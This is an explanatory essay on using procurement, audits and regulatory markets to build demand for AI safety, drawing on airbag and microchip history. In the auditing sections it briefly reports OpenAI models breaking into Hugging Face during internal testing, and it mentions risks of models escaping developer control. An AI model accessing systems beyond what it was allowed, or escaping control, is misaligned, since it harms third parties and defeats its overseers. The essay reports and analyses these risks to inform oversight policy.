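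The danger was already known in 1972, when *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems*, a paper on GM's first system, listed child-sized occupants and people sitting out of position among the problems to solve. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed serious injuries in GM's airbag cars and found that many had happened in minor or moderate crashes. Tests with dummies and animals suggested that sitting too close to the bag could be the cause.

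The government's trial gave good evidence that airbags protected adult drivers, but it could not show how passenger airbags would perform, because the Tempos had airbags only on the driver's side. Congress then required passenger airbags as well, and car makers put them in millions of cars before anyone had comparable experience of using them with families.

Waiting would have helped Congress only if someone had used the time to change the test, and the warnings had already been in print since 1972. The more specific mistake was requiring airbags to protect an unbelted man without also limiting the harm they could do to a child. Regulators allowed weaker airbags in 1997, and in 2000 they added dummies representing small women and children to the required tests. Meanwhile, car makers ran campaigns telling parents to put children in the back seat, and GM wrote to 7 million owners.

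### What each policy added, and when

The federal purchase orders of 1985 to 1987 helped because they came early, when Ford needed a reason to finish a design and everyone else needed proof that it worked. They did little to lower the price. The phased rule, which began to apply with the 1987 models, created the pressure that GM's experiment had lacked, because every car maker knew that its competitors would have to spend money too. Chrysler's advertising and customers' good experiences then decided which technology won. The 1991 law extended airbags to the passenger seat and to the cheapest cars.

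Guaranteed sales also brought costs down. One supplier told Abeles and colleagues that the cost of the basic unit fell from over $200 to less than $50 in about 15 years. Their rough learning curve implies that the cost of a complete system fell about 13% with each doubling of output, slower than the 20% in the earlier example. The Tempo estimates show that much of the saving came from making more units each year, and a mandate can increase annual output faster than a government purchase of a few thousand cars can.

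Other countries also benefited, as they had from Germany's solar subsidies. Airbag production in Europe rose from 7.8 million in 1995 to about 25 million in 2000, although Europe did not require them. By then suppliers had large factories and cheaper sensors, and customers elsewhere had seen from American drivers' experience what airbags could do.

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts were a much cheaper policy, and they were an option throughout. NHTSA calculated in 1984 that if laws in every state got 70% of people to wear the belts already in their cars, they would prevent 5,920 to 7,510 deaths a year. It estimated that airbags across the front of every car would prevent 4,410 to 8,960, assuming that few people wore belts. Car makers campaigned for the belt laws partly to escape the airbag rule, and by 2004 every state but one had such a law.

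## Governments as first buyers: from microchips to AI contracts

The US government's order for 5,000 cars with airbags was too small to make airbags cheap, but about two decades earlier, in 1962, federal agencies had bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of silicon. By 1978 the agencies' share of purchases had fallen to a tenth, because computer makers and other private customers had become the main buyers. Chips are a favourite example of a government starting a market by being its first customer. Several groups now want governments to do something similar for safer AI by writing safety requirements into their contracts.

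### Chips for missiles and the Moon

By the late 1950s, military electronics had so many separate parts that failures threatened routine operations. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command. The Air Force wanted devices at least ten times more reliable than the parts it was using.

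The first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, but they were small and used little power. In a demonstration computer built for the Air Force in 1961, 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Few private customers would have paid extra for smaller size and lower power use, but NASA did for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force did for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

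History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* gives these figures for all federal purchases.

| Year | Government share | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Total chip sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

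Other estimates are lower for some years. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives 55% for 1965. All the estimates show the share falling steeply, even though the government spent more each year.

Apollo probably gets too much credit for starting the microchip market. FedTech (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s, and Chiappa (2015), in *Gov. & the machine(s) we love*, cites a book on the Apollo computer for the same share in 1963. That share is hard to reconcile with the sales figures. The Computer History Museum estimates that Apollo used 200,000 chips costing $20 to $30 each, or $4–6 million over several years. Sixty percent of sales in 1963 alone would have been almost $10 million. The Minuteman missile program soon became the larger customer. Electronics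 World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that the company building Minuteman's guidance system bought $16 million worth of chips in 1965, about a fifth of that year's sales.

### How far the orders lowered the price

A chip cost $32 in 1961 and $1.25 ten years later, according to FedTech. Mowery attributes much of the drop to military orders. Each doubling of cumulative output lowered the production cost of early semiconductors by 20–30%, and large orders let companies reach those doublings sooner. The earliest doublings take few units, so the first buyer can lower costs substantially with a fairly small budget. The government was the main early buyer of chips, accounting for about four-fifths of all sales from 1962 to 1965.

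Competition also lowered prices. In May 1964 Fairchild, one of the two leading chip makers, cut the price of some types from $25 to $5. Electronics (1964) asked Fairchild's rivals why. One said a price war had begun. Spokesmen for Texas Instruments and Hughes said Fairchild was dumping chips that couldn't meet government specifications. Fairchild said the cheap chips differed from the military ones only in the temperature range they could withstand.

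Learning alone cannot explain a price cut of that size. Even at a learning rate of 30%, an 80% fall in cost takes four or five doublings of output, and cumulative chip sales only tripled in value during 1964 (the number of chips grew somewhat faster). Fairchild was presumably pricing for the industrial customers it hoped to win. But if the cheap chips were rejects, as its rivals claimed, military orders still helped by paying for the production runs that yielded them.

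The Air Force went further and attributed both the "birth and explosive growth" of the industry to military leadership and industry's response. There is better evidence for the military's role in the industry's growth than in its birth. Jack Kilby invented a chip at Texas Instruments in 1958 with little military research money. Mowery suggests that the prospect of large contracts worked like a prize, leading the company to spend its own funds on a product the military would want. Texas Instruments also saw the commercial potential from the beginning, so cheap chips would probably have arrived without Apollo and Minuteman, though some years later.

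The military's purchasing methods mattered as well as the amount it bought. To avoid depending on one factory, it required each supplier to find a second American company that could make an identical chip. The two companies had to share designs and enough production know-how for the chips to match, which spread knowledge that firms normally guard. The military also gave large orders to newcomers, while European defence ministries preferred established suppliers. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. By buying finished products, the government benefited from companies it had largely passed over for research contracts.

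### What an AI contract can require

The Air Force wanted reliable chips because a faulty one could ruin its missiles. A public agency that buys an AI system may suffer little when the system harms someone else, so it has to choose to make safety part of the purchase.

Suppose two companies offer a chatbot to a benefits office. One asks for $1 million. The other asks for $1.1 million because it spent $100,000 on testing. If the office chooses on price alone, the careful company loses. If it requires every bidder to submit results from the same tests, both companies have to pay for testing, and the careful one is no longer at a disadvantage. The office could also give extra marks to a system that beats the minimum, so that companies have a reason to improve beyond it.

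A test covers a system only as it was that day, so the contract also needs terms for what happens later. It can require the supplier to report serious incidents and let outside evaluators re-examine the system after a major update. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to require suppliers of the most advanced AI to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers would then have a financial stake in the safety of these systems.

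When governments favour certified AI systems, each agency doesn't have to repeat the same tests. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest learning from the US military's cybersecurity certificates, which have three levels of requirements and compulsory checks. They note that large private buyers such as Walmart and Apple also change their suppliers' behaviour by setting purchasing standards, so governments need not be the only customers that set them.

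Private customers can benefit too, if they get the same product. If a developer makes its general model safer to win a government contract, a hospital using that model gets the improvement without paying for it, but the hospital may get nothing if the developer builds a separate version for the government. Military and commercial chips eventually became separate products in this way. By the 1970s, Mowery writes, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration.

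### American rules and a proposed safety review

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the White House, sets the general rules for how agencies buy AI. Its memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 covers contracts advertised from October 2025, but not national security systems. It requires agencies to provide for testing and monitoring throughout a contract and to ensure they can switch suppliers. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Under a companion memorandum, M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use and complete an impact assessment for it. This category includes systems that help decide who receives a public benefit. Officials can waive these requirements.

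In December 2025 the office added memorandum M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and suppliers must provide documentation about their models. Governments can therefore use purchasing rules for aims other than safety.

None of these memoranda makes a sale depend on an outside safety test. In a letter to the president on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed giving federal contracts only to developers whose models had completed an evaluation before release and received approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests models by agreement with several developers, would design the evaluation. It would cover cyberattacks and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological,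 nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic had recently developed Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and the White House was reportedly planning to screen such models.

The review would apply only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous year or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted developers to report incidents whether or not a model was on sale, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos before any public release. A contract condition would not bind a developer that didn't want government business, so the group's letter also included requests for compulsory reporting under existing defence law and for an enforcement office that could impose penalties.

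A pass-or-fail test gives a company little reason to do better than the minimum. The letter's proposal for a public catalogue of test methods and findings, with exceptions for secrets, might do more for the wider market. A bank or hospital could use it to compare developers, which would help with the "lemons" problem.

The administration chose a weaker rule. An executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but Fortune (2026) describes the review as voluntary and reported in August that details had been scarce. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, complained of "constantly changing dictates". A company is less likely to invest in meeting a requirement that may change before its product is ready.

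### Buying AI for British defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence used to take an average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a Washington think tank brief, supports the faster route but warns that the ministry's contracts still suit ships and tanks better than software that changes. An AI system may pass its tests and then fail six months later because the data it receives or an enemy's tactics have changed.

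The brief proposes that suppliers provide fresh safety evidence at each stage of a contract, in proportion to the risk. Routine retraining would need only a quick check, while a new design or use would need a fuller one. The contract would also specify what triggers a decision to retrain, such as falling accuracy or reports from operators, and name the person responsible. It would include money for monitoring, because unfunded tasks tend not to get done.

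CSIS also wants the ministry to become a better-informed customer. Purchasing staff would take AI courses, and those handling riskier systems would get specialist training. Buyers and sellers would agree on a common way to describe what a system does. The AI Model Arena, a pilot project that tests models in realistic missions and against simulated attacks, would become permanent.

The proposal most likely to create a new market is to buy AI assurance separately. AI assurance means services and tools that measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system can be trusted. Today a developer may choose and pay the firm that checks its product. Under the CSIS plan, the ministry would hire the testers itself, so they would have less reason to please the developer. The ministry could also become their anchor buyer. A civilian certificate would count towards approval for defence work, with extra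 checks for military conditions.

These are one think tank's recommendations, and the ministry has yet to show that they work together. Repeated testing slows purchasing, and someone will have to decide which updates count as routine. The brief also recommends that contracts guarantee the ministry's "freedom of action". Suppliers would have to give notice before withdrawing a service, and the ministry could recover the model from a neutral third party if the supplier refused access. These terms would protect soldiers who rely on the system, but they would also make it harder for a supplier to object to how the ministry uses it.

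### Anthropic and the Department of War

The same conflict had already arisen in the United States. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration later renamed the Department of War. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company a few days to agree.

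Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with a phase-out period, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally applies that label to suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to do harm, and the label can stop defence contractors from using a supplier's products in their military work.

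The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it described as already illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. This objection has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know that a system will not become unavailable during an operation because its maker disapproves.

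Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of someone's life. On this view, restricting use to "any lawful purpose" is a weak safeguard where the technology is newest.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

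The government did not get Anthropic to loosen its limits in February, but it showed other suppliers what could happen if they refused. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though it said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a standard AI clause that would require suppliers to report security incidents and to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The reporting requirement could make AI safer, but the licensing requirement could remove a safeguard by preventing suppliers from restricting lawful uses.

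The dispute is also relevant to plans for a government safety review. A department that decides whether a developer's model passes could use the review as a bargaining tool in a dispute with that developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants reviewers to step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review.

### Barring Chinese models from federal work

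In 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs' report calls this a security risk that would take years to undo and recommends supporting American open models instead.

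The ban could affect more than government offices, because a contractor that has to remove a Chinese model from its federal projects might remove it everywhere to avoid maintaining two systems. That would create demand for American alternatives, but not necessarily for safer ones. Knowing where a developer is based helps a buyer judge the risk of foreign interference, but not how often the model gives dangerous advice, and an untested American model would satisfy the rule. Agencies would also need to know which model each product they buy uses. The disclosure clause that CSIS recommends for Britain would help, since it requires suppliers to name the underlying models and the countries where they run.

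### Small firms, small budgets and unskilled buyers

A safety requirement can keep out the companies a government most wants to attract. An assessment that costs $200,000 adds 2% to a $10 million contract but 40% to a $500,000 one. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of meeting American defence standards creates barriers to entry. In Britain, ten suppliers already receive 39% of the defence ministry's procurement budget, while much of the country's AI talent works in smaller firms.

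The revenue and spending thresholds in the American proposal would exempt small developers, and reusing civilian certificates would save them from paying for certification twice. The history of chips suggests that an agency that wants safety evidence from a small firm may also have to pay for the testing. The Air Force set demanding specifications for early chips and still bought from newcomers, which could afford to meet them because the government paid high prices.

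A more serious objection is that governments buy only a small share of the AI that companies sell, and small customers have little influence. Anthropic's disputed contract was worth at most $200 million, when the company's annualised revenue was about $14 billion. The American military had this problem with microchips. In 1980, when it was buying less than a tenth of the country's chips, it began a programme to obtain faster ones for its own equipment. Mowery reports that the programme was planned to take six years and cost a little over $200 million. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives, because the industry was by then designing for commercial customers.

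AI developers are in a similar position today, so a government contract alone is unlikely to change the design of a leading model. It might still persuade a developer to submit to a test or report incidents, since these cost far less than a redesign. Public orders could matter much more to a small testing company than to Anthropic. The supply-chain designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors as well as to the department, so a government can have much more power over a supplier than its own purchases give it.

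Finally, a requirement's value depends on how well the buyer can check it. CSIS cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had limited influence on British defence purchases. Tech Policy Press describes a similar problem with the American plan for federal reviews, noting that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Bringing in those researchers would improve the tests but could give the industry too much say in them. CSIS suggests temporary posts for outside specialists and a reserve force of AI experts, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants academics and independent research groups to take part.

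AI would be harder to check than a chip even if buyers had more expertise. Electronics World reported that the engineers working on Apollo had tested Fairchild's chips for a total of more than 50 million hours without a failure. They knew what each chip was supposed to do and could see at once if it failed. An agency buying a general-purpose chatbot cannot list everything people will ask it, so the agency has to decide which failures matter most and accept that the tests will miss others.

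## Independent testing and auditing of AI

Few organisations that buy AI have the skills to test it thoroughly, so they need outsiders to do it. Companies already sell this service as part of AI assurance, and governments have tried two ways to grow the industry. Britain has mainly helped the suppliers, with market research, plans for training and a small research fund. In the United States, Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to buy an audit every year, and six companies have promised the White House that they will voluntarily hire auditors.

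### Counting Britain's assurance firms

The British government first measured the industry in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion of value added (their sales minus what they bought from other firms).

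Only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that use AI and have built in-house assurance. Developers do sell useful checking tools, but a developer that checks its own system isn't independent. The 84 specialists, most of them small, produced about £360 million, which is a better guide to the independent industry's size. An earlier government study found just 17 specialists in 2023. DSIT left out universities and charities because they don't sell assurance commercially.

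DSIT projected that the industry could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics, which did the calculation, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that this assumes the industry keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's obstacles remain. That works out at 18–19% a year.

Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the projection to more than £18.8 billion if the country overcame the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The roadmap doesn't explain how the government calculated this figure. To reach it, the industry would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years, which would make it nearly five times as large as Britain's cybersecurity assurance industry was in 2024.

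The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* gives a similar figure, but for 2030, so the two projections differ by five years on when the market would reach that size. Even unmet demand in 2024 was hard to estimate, and DSIT put it anywhere between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The £6.53 billion projection is a reasonable extrapolation from a young industry's early growth, while the £18.8 billion figure is closer to an aspiration.

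### Why customers hold back

Many companies know little about the AI testing they could buy. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Just 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations.

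Those who do buy assurance mostly want to protect their reputations. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also sees this as a reason to buy. But reputation gives a company little reason to pay for tests that would uncover harms nobody could trace back to it. Demand is strongest in a niche market of financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, which are used to having their work checked.

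Customers who want assurance can't easily tell good providers from bad ones, so the lemons problem applies to the tests as well as to the products whose faults they are meant to reveal. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. When DSIT published its report, Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

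Testers also need information that companies are reluctant to share, such as training data, the model itself or records of how managers make decisions. A developer already has this information for its own systems, which may be why developers are the largest group of suppliers of assurance. Yet members of the public told DSIT's researchers that they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits to protect.

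### What the British government did

DSIT promised its roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. The government had considered three ways to help customers recognise good testing: certifying the people who do it, certifying particular methods, or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with the people. Certifying a method too early might suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make firms slow to adopt something better. It also takes time, as cybersecurity products typically need six months to a year to get through a comparable scheme. Accrediting firms would also depend on agreed standards, and few exist.

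Even certifying people will require a lot of preparation. The government planned to bring together a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would spend its first year on groundwork such as a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also define the skills testers need and list the information they require for each kind of test. Professional certificates or a register would come later.

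The plan doesn't require developers to let testers in. Secure enclaves may partly solve this problem. These are protected computing environments in which outsiders can test a system without gaining general access to its secrets, and the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried them out. They could reassure a developer that is worried about leaks, but not persuade one that doesn't want an audit.

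The roadmap's main financial commitment is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, meant for new ways of testing highly capable systems. The fund is more than 20 times what the government gave four teams in an earlier competition to develop checks for bias, but only about 1% of the assurance industry's annual value added. It is push funding, so it doesn't provide a buyer for the resulting products.

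The fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry updated on 28 July, still said that the fund "will issue" the money and listed no awards. Such databases can be out of date, so this is only weak evidence of a delay.

The barriers seem to have persisted in defence and security. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that both supply and demand remain limited. A techUK summary under the same title lists familiar problems, including skills shortages, trouble sharing information and confusion about what providers offer. The study came out four months after the roadmap, too soon to judge the roadmap's effects. But the study also identifies slow procurement and a lack of long-term funding as barriers, and a code of ethics won't solve either.

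### What a serious audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for auditing the leading developers. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its products. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so an audit limited to products on sale would have missed that risk.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour by the system, which ranges from giving false medical information to pursuing the wrong goal. The third is the theft of models or customers' data, and the fourth is social harm, such as addiction to AI. For each risk, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

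A developer might claim that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. In a basic audit, auditors might repeat the company's test on the version that customers use. For a more thorough audit, they would investigate whether employees use a version without those safeguards, whether the company left out unfavourable results, and whether a manager facing a deadline could switch the safeguards off. This would require interviewing staff and seeing internal records, including how the company trained the model and used its computing power.

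Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's own claims. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform audits at level 3 or 4.

Developers keep changing their systems, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. Periodic reviews would be enough for management and safety culture, which change more slowly.

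There is some evidence that outside testing works. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found faults that developers then corrected before release. But both are government bodies that don't depend on developers for income, so their success doesn't show that an auditor would report problems as frankly to a paying client. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that test AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain from the demand the paper proposes to create.

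### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this the most significant difference from the AI safety laws in California and New York, neither of which requires independent audits.

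The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

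The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. A developer could therefore pass by promising little and keeping its promises. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to address ten topics, including model theft and the risks of AI that the company uses only internally. Critics can also read the framework and complain that it is too weak.

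The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. It can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require it to read sensitive documents at the developer's offices and may restrict note-taking.

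The auditor's report must describe the method, any important breaches and the conflicts of interest of the people involved. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report with its secrets redacted. The copy it must send to the state may also be redacted. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

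The biggest gap is in the standard for audits, which must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) repeats the phrase without identifying any standards for AI. Accountants have detailed standards, but auditors of advanced AI have little more than proposals. The Act's definitions also don't explain what counts as a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer a large consulting contract. Its audit provisions don't stop a developer from replacing its auditor every year.

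The law has two strengths as a way to start a market: it gave auditors almost 18 months' notice to hire and train people, and they can expect repeat business. A developer may eventually be able to follow federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits that are at least roughly as strict. The law's weakness is that probably only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered.

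### Six auditors by the end of December

The White House Accord creates demand much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on some in early December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

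The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident. But the commitments do not specify what evidence the auditor may see, what would make it independent, or whether anyone outside the company will read its findings. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably pay for the audit too.

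Auditors are also due to arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to check, which is an odd order. They could use that month to help write better standards, but they would then be checking compliance with rules they had helped to draft. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has never tested an advanced model.

Even so, the Accord could give auditors a year's experience inside the leading companies before the Illinois law requires its first audits. But voluntary demand can disappear quickly, as carbon removal suppliers learned when Microsoft paused its purchases. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding.

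### Regulatory markets

Under both American schemes, companies largely write the standards that auditors will check them against. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose instead that governments choose the goals and private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching them.

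Suppose a government wants medical chatbots to give dangerous advice in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. It puts that target into law but doesn't say how to meet it. Private organisations devise their own methods and apply for licences to act as regulators. One might test every update before release, while another monitors live conversations. Every company that sells a medical chatbot must sign up with a licensed regulator of its choice and pay that regulator's fees.

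Each regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and enforces them. The government watches the regulators and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence if that regulator's clients keep missing the target.

Requiring companies to buy regulation before they can sell a chatbot would solve the problem of weak demand. It would also reward regulators for finding cheaper and better tests, which they could sell to more clients. Unlike the American officials who committed to one type of nuclear reactor in 1962, the government would avoid committing itself to one technical method.

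The plan depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. Dangerous medical advice is common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the lax regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the strict one. The government usually couldn't tell from their results which regulator was stricter. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without.

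### When auditors compete to be lenient

Tomei and colleagues point out that private regulators would compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate. If two regulators charge the same fee, a company has a reason to choose the less demanding one. Ordinary auditors face the same pressure to be lenient, since a dissatisfied developer can hire someone else next year. In a market with few clients, losing one could cost an auditor much of its income.

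Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have already faced the conflict of interest that arises when those being assessed pay the assessor. Moody's was charging borrowers for ratings by the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging borrowers in 1974. Its ratings then rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

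In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became less accurate at predicting which borrowers would default. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve quality.

Reputation should discourage auditors from being lenient, since companies have little reason to buy an approval that nobody trusts, but it may work too slowly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its reputation and most of its business after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but by then investors had lost their money. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so keeping the consulting work could have mattered to Andersen as much as the audit fee. A single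 scandal doesn't show how common such failures are.

Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, and requiring people who move between an auditor and a developer to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor. The paper also proposes a non-profit body that would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

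These measures would make leniency riskier, but lenient auditors would still win clients as long as developers choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a more direct remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

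The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI company's safety. Still, a second team could rerun many of an AI auditor's tests, and the payment system would be simple to copy. Illinois could collect a fee from each large developer and assign each developer an auditor. This would cost taxpayers little and prevent developers from dismissing a strict auditor.

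Random assignment works only if every auditor on the list is competent, because a developer assigned a bad one could not refuse. Illinois would therefore have to decide who is qualified, and could use a skills framework like the one Britain has planned.

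## Start-ups selling AI safety tools, and their first customers

A company that tests or protects AI systems has to pay its engineers before any customer pays it. Governments and foundations fund some of this early work, but most of their money goes to researchers at universities and charities. Start-ups depend more on private investors, who expect paying customers fairly soon. The first products to sell are therefore mostly ones that protect the buyer, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from leaking company secrets.

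### Grants mostly pay for research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects, so the average grant is about £450,000.

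One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Other grants support economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives for AI systems, and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training easier to predict. This work is all closer to basic research than to product development.

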